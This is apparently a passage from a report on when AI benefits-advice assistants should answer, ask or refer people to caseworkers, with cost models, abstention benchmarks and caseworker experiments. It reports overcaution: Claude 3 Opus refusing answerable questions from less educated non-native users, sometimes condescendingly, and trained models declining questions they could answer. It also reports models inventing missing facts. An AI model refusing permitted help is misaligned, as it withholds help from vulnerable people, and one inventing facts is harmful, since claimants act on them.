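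Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that this ranking is best when humans can take only a fixed share of cases. In practice, the service sets a minimum for the human's advantage, refers every case above it, and raises the minimum as capacity shrinks. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) derived the same kind of threshold, using the difference between the model's expected loss and the human's.

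Ranking by accuracy assumes every error costs the same. If an error would cost the first person £500 and the second £2,000, the caseworker's help is worth £90 to the first and £100 to the second, so the second should get the slot. The same reasoning applies to warm handovers. If the assistant is 70% confident for both the ordinary and the vulnerable user in the table, answering is cheaper than a cold referral for both. A warm handover that fails 5% of the time saves £320 over answering for the vulnerable user, but only £72.50 for the ordinary one. A service with few warm handovers should therefore keep them mainly for vulnerable users.

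Caseworkers' capacity also varies from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) accounts for the loss from delay in a congested queue, whereas earlier work on learning to defer usually assumed a fixed loss from deferring and an immediate human response. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives how the threshold for deferring should change with the backlog. The assistant should refer a question only if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the loss from adding one more case to the queue.

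For example, suppose that an hour's wait costs £5, a case takes a caseworker two hours on average, and the caseworker is always right. Joining an empty queue costs £10. Joining behind ten other people costs £110, because the case takes an average of 22 hours to be finished. If a wrong answer costs £500, the threshold falls from 98% to 78%. (The full rule also counts the delay to people referred later.) If an assistant follows this rule, it will therefore give more wrong answers when the agency cuts its helpline staff.

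Saketos and colleagues identified a further problem. The system gets feedback on its accuracy only when a human reviews a case. If it overestimates its accuracy on one kind of question, it stops referring those questions and never gets the feedback needed to correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come back. An agency could guard against the same mistake by having caseworkers check a sample of the assistant's high-confidence answers.

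That model assumes everyone who joins the queue stays in it. On a benefits helpline, people hang up and ring again, because nobody else can give them the benefit. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, built a queueing model for US food assistance that includes these repeat calls. They show that the standard staffing formula, which assumes callers who hang up never ring back, recommends too few staff.

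Suppose callers abandon 40% of calls, and 80% of those who hang up try again, with the same odds each time. Each person then makes 1.47 calls on average, and about 12% never get through. So d is much lower than the 40% abandonment rate in the call log. But 100 new referrals produce an average of 147 calls, and the extra calls lengthen the queue for everyone, including people who never used the assistant.

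Caseworkers may also become less accurate as they handle more cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with the number of cases the person has already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on how many they receive. An assistant that refers too freely on a busy afternoon could therefore raise w, d and h together.

### What should trigger a referral

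A service could tell the language model about these trade-offs and let it decide when to refer, but models differ in how readily they refer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and asked whether it would act on the prediction or pass the case to a human. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, passed on half when it was 91%.

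In a further test, where the right threshold was 75%, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default and 87% when the researchers stated the costs and had it reason for longer. Newer models may do better, but comparing a score with a threshold is simple arithmetic that ordinary software can do reliably. The model can supply the evidence, such as a confidence score or a sign that the person is ill, and fixed rules can determine what happens next.

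Those rules need triggers. Each trigger will sometimes go off needlessly and sometimes miss a person who needs help, and these two mistakes cause different harms.

| Source | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | High-risk topic, such as immigration status or eviction | Someone who only wanted the name of a form has to queue | The person follows a general rule that does not fit their case |
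| Question | Deadline | Someone with months left takes an urgent slot | The person loses a right that later advice cannot restore |
| Question | Appeal | Someone who could have filled in the form alone has to wait | The person argues the wrong point or leaves out key evidence |
| Question | Alleged fraud | A person reporting an ordinary change of circumstances is alarmed | The person admits something or agrees to repay money before getting advice |
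| Answer | Low confidence | The person loses an answer that was right | The person acts on an answer that was wrong |
| Answer | Missing guidance | A poor search sends someone to a human for a published fact | The assistant makes up a plausible rule |
| Person | Disclosed difficulty, such as illness or limited English | Someone who mentioned it in passing loses a quick answer | The person gets a phone number they cannot use |
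| Person | Distress | A blunt message takes up a caseworker's time | The person gives up, or reaches a caseworker too late |
| Person | Request for a human | The caseworker repeats what the assistant could have said | The person goes round in circles and leaves |

If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, a trigger should go off when the chance that the person needs help is above F / (F + M). With a false alarm at £30 and a missed deadline at £970, that is 3%. Many of the alarms would then be false, and sending all of them to caseworkers would overload them. The assistant should therefore respond to a possible deadline first with a step that takes little effort, such as asking for the date on the letter. It can then refer the person if the date shows that the matter is urgent.

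In fraud and appeal cases, it matters which human helps. An agency's caseworker can explain the process, but the same agency is investigating the claimant or made the decision being appealed. A charity's caseworker or a solicitor can advise the claimant on what to say to the agency.

CCMA's *Designing Handoffs* (2026), a guide from a British trade body for contact centres, suggests letting an automated system try three times to understand what someone wants before passing them to a human. It says people who are vulnerable or in financial difficulty should go straight to a human at the first sign of either. The cost model supports this if the human line works, but the rule depends on people disclosing their difficulty. CCMA also warns that customers soon learn to game systems that respond to emotion. A plain request for a human should work as well as an angry one, because otherwise people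 will write angry messages to get through.

Distress is a poor trigger for referral if the software detects it late. In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers, half of whom supervised an AI system that handled routine chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the chats that workers took over with similar ones that humans had handled throughout. When monitoring software called in a worker because the problem was beyond the AI, ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in the human-only chats. When the trigger was the customer's frustration, the rate of repeat contacts was 6 percentage points higher and ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale.

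The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, and workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. When workers stepped in earlier on their own initiative, ratings fell by only 0.52 and repeat contacts may have fallen slightly. The customers who became frustrated may also have had harder problems, which the matching could not fully account for. Still, the results support referring users before they become upset, for example after a second failed attempt to answer the same question.

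### Choosing the form of help

A clarifying question is the least burdensome response when one missing fact would settle the matter. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) treats asking as a trade-off between the regret that a wrong guess would cause and the drawbacks of the question, including that some people leave without answering. Suppose a wrong answer would cost a vulnerable user £2,000, and one more fact would raise the assistant's confidence in its answer from 70% to 95%. The user's expected loss is £600 if the assistant answers now and £100 if it gets the fact first. If users who leave lose £1,600, asking is still worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of those asked leave. One question will usually pass that test, but a long questionnaire may not.

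The assistant should ask a clarifying question only when different replies would lead to different answers. A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) applies this test, but it tells the model to answer an ambiguous question if it can reliably give only one distinct answer across the possible readings. This is risky for benefits advice. Suppose an assistant could answer reliably if £33,000 was the person's whole income, but not if they also had a State Pension. Under this prompt, it would give the first answer without asking. It should ask about other income, or at least state its assumption that £33,000 is the total.

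If the person cannot supply the missing fact, the assistant should give a partial answer. This should state any deadline and tell the person to put off any step that is hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a claim, until they have had advice. Someone who needs more than this should be referred, in one of three ways.

A cold referral suits someone who has the time and ability to follow it up. It should lead to a service that handles the problem and is open. MaPS tells creditors not to refer people to debt advice for problems it won't resolve, such as a dispute over the balance.

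In a callback, the caseworker rings the person at an agreed time. MaPS recommends this for people who are at work, feel overwhelmed or need to gather their papers. The bank NatWest uses callbacks with the debt adviser PayPlan, which makes PayPlan responsible for getting in touch. A callback fails if the person misses the call or if it comes after the deadline in their letter, so the service should schedule it before then and try more than once.

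A warm handover suits people who are unlikely to manage either of these. The best evidence that the form of referral affects d comes from American health clinics. Ruiz Escobar, Pathak and Blanchard (2021), in *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, reviewed 35 studies, nearly all with a high risk of bias. In one randomised trial, 41% of families whom clinics referred directly to a preschool programme connected with it, compared with 18% of those they referred indirectly. In Colorado, the share of patients who connected with a food charity rose from 5% to 75% after clinics switched to direct referrals. However, only 6% of the patients referred there enrolled in food assistance, so people who reach a service may still not get the help they were referred for.

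The person who takes over must also be able to act, so the cost model counts someone as having got through only if they reach a human who can help. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes a pilot in New York that added live chat to the chatbot for a food programme for mothers and young children. The chat staff had no access to the case systems and often had to refer people to local agencies. The state decided to improve the chatbot instead.

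CCMA recommends giving the caseworker the person's aim, a summary and the full transcript, so that the person doesn't have to repeat themselves. The transcript matters because the assistant's summary could repeat a misunderstanding, and because the caseworker may need to correct something the assistant said. The person should agree to this first, since the conversation may mention their health or immigration status.

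Outside office hours, a warm handover is usually impossible, and a phone number is less useful because the person has to remember to ring the next day. SCVO, the umbrella body for Scottish charities, suggests hiding a live chat box when nobody can respond and showing opening hours and other ways to get in touch. An assistant can also book a callback and save the conversation for the caseworker. But if someone writes on Friday night about an appeal due on Monday, a callback on Tuesday is too late. The assistant should tell them how to lodge the appeal before the deadline, say whether they can send the evidence later, and give the number of any advice line open over the weekend.

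## Benchmark tests of whether models decline when they should

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with marked answers, which testers can use to estimate how often different models are right and how often they abstain. The benchmark closest to benefits advice is CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia and colleagues published in February 2026. The 11 models they tested hardly ever abstained.

### CitizenQuery-UK

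The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and used the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to write questions and reference answers from them. The model wrote these for invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, in a style based on real forum posts, mostly from Reddit. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, from benefits to driving. The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of the pairs and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500. The models answered from memory, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate GOV.UK Chat is, since it fetches official pages and has its own accuracy figures.

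The scoring had four steps:

1. A small classifier labels each reply as an answer or an abstention, and abstentions drop out of the accuracy score.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the reply into single claims, having already split the reference answer into single facts.
3. The same model checks whether the reference answer supports each claim.
4. Software combines two shares into a score. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1.

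score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reply makes 12 claims, 6 of which are supported, and the reference contains 8 facts, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6.

Mean scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with GPT-5.2 at 0.81. Most replies scored higher than these means (GPT-5.2's median was 0.96), but a minority scored very badly and lowered the averages. Abstention rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. The classifier wrongly flags about 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions, so only Kimi's rate was clearly above the noise. With three worked examples in the prompt, the highest abstention rate was still only 1.58%, for Llama 3.1 8B, and six of the 11 mean scores fell while five rose.

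The replies were also much longer than the reference answers. On average, Gemini 3 Flash made about 5 more claims than the reference contained, and Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's high score. An average reference answer, at about 500 characters, probably contains ten or so facts. A reply with 27 claims would then need support for 21 of them to score 0.87. Either many claims restated the same facts, or the checking model accepted claims that the reference did not contain. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the checking model on a sample of 100 outputs, but it is safer to use the scores to compare models than to measure how much of a reply is true. Some reference answers are also poor. One published example is contradictory, since it gives three weeks as the usual time for a refund and then adds "but it can take up to 10 days".

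A good assistant should answer nearly every question on this test, so low abstention is not in itself a failure. The researchers told the question-writing model to ask only about definite information that the page contained. They also adjusted its instructions to stop the reference answers from needlessly sending people to other authorities. A reply that answers the question and also recommends an expert counts as an answer, so an assistant could tell every user to ring a charity and still have an abstention rate of 0%.

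The badly wrong answers are more worrying, because the model should have held back in these cases. The Open Data Institute gives an example from Qwen3-32B, the model that never abstained. It told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. So even a dataset built from answerable questions includes some where the best response is to ask for a missing fact.

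### Questions without a definite answer

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the opposite case by running 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that have no definite answer as written. The questions fall into six overlapping groups, shown here with invented examples from benefits and tax.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing context | "My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give back my Winter Fuel Payment?" |
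| Unclear intent | "How do I appeal?", from someone who has received two decisions |
| False premise | "How do I claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland?", where it is not available |
| Out of date | "What is the State Pension age?", put to a model trained before the age began to rise |
| Unknown answer | "What will the State Pension be in 2040?" |
| Subjective | "Is it fair to tax savings interest?" |

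The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but every model's results varied widely, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstaining about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

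These results are not comparable with those from CitizenQuery-UK, because Kirichenko and colleagues counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions. Under their definition, an assistant abstains if it states the £35,000 limit and warns that other income counts. CitizenQuery-UK's classifier would probably label the same reply an answer with a disclaimer.

Surprisingly, two reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, abstained less than the ordinary models they were trained from. The drop averaged 24% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, which often made up the missing information. Letting s1.1 write out more working made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

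The models often wrote doubts in their working but still gave a definite answer. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax experiment showed a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores noticing a missing fact separately from abstaining because of it. An assistant could use doubt in the working as a trigger for a clarifying question or a referral, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting such doubt also produced more false alarms. They got better results from a simple instruction describing when not to answer, which increased abstention without many more needless refusals.

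All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). Each question came in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. The models could abstain in either version.

When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions. Two Gemini models abstained on about 6%, three Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

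The small increase is partly due to the difficulty of the questions. A model that has never come across a finding cannot tell whether the right option is missing, so it can reasonably abstain either way. Some 2026 models decline far more readily than others, even within one company's range, so an agency that replaces its model could unintentionally change how often its assistant abstains. A high abstention rate alone does not show that a model declines when it should, because ChatGPT Astra would have abstained in most of the same cases even if the right answer had been among the options.

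Developers are also training models to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline and to name the missing information, which a model must do to ask a clarifying question. The model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the harm reasoning training does to abstention is reversible.

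### When the retrieved text is not enough

An assistant that answers from retrieved passages has to recognize when they don't answer the question. The simplest test of this is SQuAD 2.0, an older dataset that pairs questions with short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. In *SAGE-QA* (November 2026), frontier models from the Claude and Gemini families still answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 29% to 51%. Training them on the task reduced these errors.

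Official guidance often answers only part of a question, or answers it only for some people. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (May 2026), an entry to a contest on answering questions from documents in multi-turn conversations, reports separate scores for such cases. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 out of 1 on fully answerable questions, 0.61 on partly answerable ones and 0.34 on underspecified ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's scores were almost the same. When there was no supporting text, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an "I don't know" response 79% of the time, compared with only 24% for Qwen2.5-32B.

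The low score on underspecified questions matters most for benefits advice. The contest's organisers had found that models tend to pick one plausible reading of a question and answer that, even when the prompt tells them to ask for more information. GOV.UK Chat's winter fuel reply had the same fault. So an assistant may need a separate check for missing facts as well as an instruction to ask clarifying questions.

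*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) tested how models respond when their documents are out of date. It used the wiki for the video game Minecraft because the pages are dated. The researchers gave 27 models a search tool that covered only pages from before April 2025, then asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented later. For example, one question was about how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the search returned pages only on iron, gold and diamond armour. An assistant is in the same position when someone asks about a new benefit and it has pages only on last year's benefits.

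| | No search | One search | Up to two more searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing (unanswerable questions) | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy score (answerable questions) | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Retrieval helped models recognise gaps, but they still missed nearly half of them. Letting models search again when they judged the passages insufficient made them miss more gaps and hardly improved their accuracy, apparently because the extra related text made answers look better supported than they were.

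Some models denied that the new item existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give no protection, then offered the figure for gold armour. In benefits advice, the same mistake could stop someone from claiming a new payment. It would also be hard for the user to spot, because the reply sounds like a correction.

Thakur and colleagues opened each question with a sentence or so about the player's situation. When they removed this background, all ten models they retested abstained more often. The background had led the search to return familiar pages that did not contain the missing fact. People who ask about benefits also tend to explain their situation first, and an assistant needs those details to apply the rules. One remedy is to search with both the full message and the question alone, and check the retrieved passages against the question alone.

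Neither newer nor larger models were better at admitting gaps in their knowledge. Special training helped, but it also made models decline questions they could have answered. Trust-Align 3B admitted ignorance on 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Abstain-R1 showed the same trade-off in this test. The models might also have done better if warned that the game could contain newer items, but the researchers did not try this. A benefits assistant should be given a similar warning, along with the date of its guidance.

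### Who gets refused

Abstaining more often for vulnerable users can harm them, even if it seems cautious. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found a case of this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, English fluency and country, but the right answers stayed the same.

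Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Its refusal rate barely changed for users who were only less educated or only foreign. In one reply, it wrote that the terms were outside the user's experience in a small village and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." It answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers classed about 44% of its refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 8B refused fewer than 2% of questions from any group.

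Adding a user biography could also lower accuracy. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a biography, 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian, and 69.3% when it described a less educated one. GPT-4's accuracy in the same comparison stayed between 95% and 97%. Llama 3 8B was less accurate with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text, rather than who the user was, may have caused some of its errors.

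The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But people do describe themselves when they ask about benefits, and some assistants now remember details from earlier conversations. An agency would want its assistant to notice limited English and respond with simpler wording or a warm handover. Claude 3 Opus instead withheld an answer it could give and offered no other source of help.

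Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study in conference proceedings in March 2026 but tested models from 2024. Refusals have since become rarer. In *HealMed* (August 2026), which covers medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) also found fewer needless refusals in most newer model families, though not in Google's Gemma. Refusal rates still depended on the user's described race, gender and religion.

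Worse answers may be a more lasting problem than refusals. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on requests for writing help, each phrased in less and more fluent English. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions, partly because models copied the user's vocabulary and style. That copying would do less damage in an answer about tax than in a cover letter. CitizenQuery-UK could be used to test this directly for public services, because each question comes with the invented user's education, income and digital skills.

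### Putting a price on errors and refusals

In their 2025 tax test, Jurayj and colleagues put a dollar cost on errors and charged $270 for each refusal. GPT-5 cost $299 per case when it answered everything, with a margin of error of $288. Sending everyone to a human would have been slightly cheaper, but the margin is so wide that the comparison could easily go the other way.

In the cheapest systems, the language model translated the facts of a case into a short program, and ordinary software ran it to calculate the tax. If the program failed to run, the system declined to answer, a form of abstention that requires no confidence score. In the versions below, the researchers also supplied a hand-made translation of the tax rules and five similar cases as examples.

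| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one program | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two programs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, one program | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two programs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, program must agree with direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

Requiring agreement reduced each model's errors by three, but it nearly doubled GPT-5's cost while cutting GPT-4.1's by more than four-fifths. GPT-5's wrong answers cost $2.28 per case with or without the check, so its five extra refusals explain the whole increase. For GPT-4.1, the cost of wrong answers fell from about $234 per case to $2.28, although a few large errors can change this figure substantially. The last system made no mistakes but cost nine times as much as GPT-5 with one program, because it declined more than half the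 cases.

A service that tracked only its error rate would have chosen that last system. But the test's prices are too low for some mistakes and for every refusal. Underpaying by less than $5,000 costs nothing in this test, although the taxpayer still owes the money. The $270 charge for a refusal assumes that everyone the system turns away gets a correct return from somebody else. That may be fair for people who can afford a tax preparer, but it is a poor estimate for a claimant who cannot get through to a helpline. The cases also contain all the facts needed, and the researchers who wrote them edited the tax rules to remove ambiguity.

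### What a test of referral would need

None of these benchmarks covers where a person should go after the model declines. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable. A test of referral would need at least four, one each for answering, asking, giving a partial answer and referring. Small changes to one question can produce all four.

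| What the user writes | Best response |
|---|---|
| "My total taxable income is £33,000. Do I have to give back my Winter Fuel Payment?" | Answer: no |
| "My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give it back?" | Ask for total taxable income |
| The same question, then "I don't know what counts" | Partial answer: give the £35,000 limit and explain what counts |
| "HMRC took the payment back, but my total income was only £33,000." | Refer to HMRC, which can check its records |

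An assistant that always answers or always refers gets one of these right. Testers would also have to play the user, with a list of facts to reveal only if the assistant asks for them. Otherwise a clarifying question would look the same as a refusal.

Each question also needs to state what the user stands to lose. Testers could give the same question to a user with savings and to one who cannot pay this month's rent, and assign a level of harm to a wrong answer and to getting no help. They would also have to specify which kinds of referral are available, and use a real service's records to set the chance of getting through.

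The harm from a wrong answer is hardest to quantify for immigration questions, which are also the least tested. CitizenQuery-UK includes them, but Majithia and colleagues do not report a separate immigration score, and none of the other benchmarks has one either. Testers who cannot quantify the harm of losing the right to stay in a country could instead set a maximum error rate for immigration answers.

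Finally, a referral should count as correct only if the service handles the problem, covers the person's area, is open before any deadline and has the authority to help. Anna, whose marriage has broken down, needs a registered immigration adviser, so testers should mark a referral to an unregistered community group as wrong even if its staff speak her language. Services close and move, so testers would have to date their list of correct services and check it again before each use.

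## Controlled experiments with caseworkers and members of the public

Benchmarks score a model's answers, but the outcome for a claimant depends on how people use those answers. A caseworker can ignore a correct answer or pass on a wrong one. Researchers can measure how often each happens by showing people answers and controlling how many are correct. Among these experiments, the closest to benefits advice involved caseworkers who help people claim SNAP, the US programme that gives low-income households money for food.

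### How right and wrong suggestions affect caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had four years' experience on average. These caseworkers help clients apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They often cover a dozen or more programmes, so they can rarely become expert in any one.

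The researchers first used GPT-4 to write 770 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules, based on the mistakes that government auditors most often find in SNAP cases, such as misapplied deductions. Two auditors confirmed each answer. Every question comes with a card describing the client, and for 25 of them the right answer depends on that card. For example, an older client on Social Security can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a disability cannot.

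Each caseworker answered 45 questions, and the researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other tools. A control group of 31 worked without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Language models wrote the suggestions, and SNAP experts helped pick the most helpful right one and the most plausible wrong one for each question. The researchers chose which of the two each caseworker saw. Depending on the caseworker, between 53% and 100% of the suggestions were right.

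| Accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, because the questions were so hard that caseworkers working alone did slightly worse than the least accurate chatbot, which was right 53% of the time. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then began to level off. They were only 3 percentage points more accurate with nearly perfect suggestions than with good ones. On hard questions, caseworkers working alone were right 22% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When every suggestion was correct, they were right 65% of the time, so they still got about a third of the hard questions wrong after being shown the correct answer.

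Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, but the caseworkers also trusted incorrect suggestions too much. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

The researchers measured the effect of a single wrong suggestion by comparing answers to the 35 questions for which they had both a correct and an incorrect suggestion.

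| Question | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%. The researchers call this a two-thirds reduction, though it is nearer 60%. Many caseworkers gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right without the suggestion. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but accuracy also fell by more than half on the 11 medium questions.

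Caseworkers' baseline accuracy was only 49%, so an assistant that refers people to them cannot assume they will answer correctly. In the referral formula, h, the caseworker's error rate, would be 51% on these questions. The rate is probably lower in everyday work, because the questions were deliberately hard, caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily cases, and in an office they could have looked up the rules. About 37% of them failed an attention check, although the results were similar among those who passed.

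Real chatbots may also help less than these suggestions did, because caseworkers would have to write their own prompts and deal with looser replies. The chatbot made by Nava, a US company that builds public services, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 76% when answering them in free text. The answers will also go out of date as the rules change. For example, a 2025 federal law removed SNAP eligibility from many immigrants, including refugees and people granted asylum.

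### When to withhold a doubtful suggestion

None of the chatbots in this experiment ever abstained, so the case for withholding a suggestion has to be inferred from the second table. Let p be the chance that a suggestion is right. Let R be the caseworker's accuracy after a right suggestion, X their accuracy after a wrong one, and B their accuracy with none. Showing the suggestion gives more right answers when

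p × R + (1 − p) × X > B

or, rearranged, when p is greater than (B − X) / (R − X).

By this rule, the chatbot should show a suggestion on an easy question only if it is more than 81% confident. A chatbot that was right on 80% of easy questions would therefore make caseworkers slightly less accurate on them. The threshold falls to 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones, where almost any suggestion is better than a guess.

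This seems to suggest that chatbots should offer suggestions most readily on the hardest questions, but only if the caseworker has to answer alone and immediately. If a supervisor would get 90% of the hard questions right, asking the supervisor would be more accurate than using even perfect chatbot suggestions, which raised accuracy only to 68%. The chatbot could then flag the question for the supervisor.

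Access to official manuals would change the thresholds too. If looking up the rules raised a caseworker's unaided accuracy on medium questions from 54% to 70%, and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 56% to 84%. Before setting a threshold, an agency would need to measure how well its own caseworkers do on each topic with their usual tools.

The calculation also assumes that a caseworker whose chatbot has just abstained acts like one who never had a chatbot. The abstention might instead prompt them to check the rules, or they might be out of practice at deciding without the chatbot. It could also affect how they treat the chatbot's next suggestion. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with 455 people making personal finance decisions.

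Each person made eight decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They picked an option, saw any advice the AI gave and could then change their choice. One group's AI gave advice every time. The other group read that their AI would give advice only when it was likely to be useful. The researchers picked two of the middle decisions at random, and on those this group's AI showed "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

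Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of final recommendations changed the person's choice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it never had. Among everyone else, the rate was 68% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73% if it never had, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think that constant advice tires people who are confident in their own judgement, and that abstaining gives them a rest.

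That is mildly encouraging for a caseworkers' chatbot, since ignoring correct suggestions was a large part of the problem in the SNAP experiment. But the AI that always advised had used two of its turns to recommend an alternative that was sometimes no better than the person's own choice, which may have made confident people less receptive. People who rate themselves highly are also not necessarily experts.

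### Nava's chatbot in everyday use

Nava also tried its chatbot in real casework, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). The chatbot answers from approved sources and cites them. When a question is outside its scope, it says it doesn't know or gives a link to the topic.

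About 65% of the caseworkers with access to the chatbot used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The pilot compared caseworkers with and without the chatbot, but it was too small, and too few people answered the final survey, to show whether the chatbot made the work easier. Chen and colleagues also report a 40% improvement in accuracy. This estimate comes from the randomised experiment, where it would mean a gain of about 20 percentage points over the unaided 49%.

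According to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some caseworkers ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed, while others didn't use it because they felt they already knew the answer. Skipping the chatbot on familiar questions may be sensible, given how much damage wrong suggestions did on easy ones. Caseworkers also wanted every answer to show the date of its last update, because they were afraid of passing on old rules.

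During the pilot, the chatbot could not list nearby shelters, hotlines or agencies, so it could explain a programme but not tell the caseworker where to send a client who needed a bed that night. Some caseworkers found it quicker to give clients a phone number than to open the chatbot, so human caseworkers can also fall back on cold referrals when they are busy.

The chatbot's replies were written at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade. A caseworker can put them into simpler words, but a claimant using the chatbot alone would not have that help.

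### Caddy and the supervisor's approval

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, added a second human check. Its assistant, Caddy, drafts answers for advisers, and a supervisor approves each draft before the adviser sees it. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process:

1. A client brings a problem to an adviser, who types a question into Caddy.
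2. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor edits the draft if necessary, then approves or rejects it.
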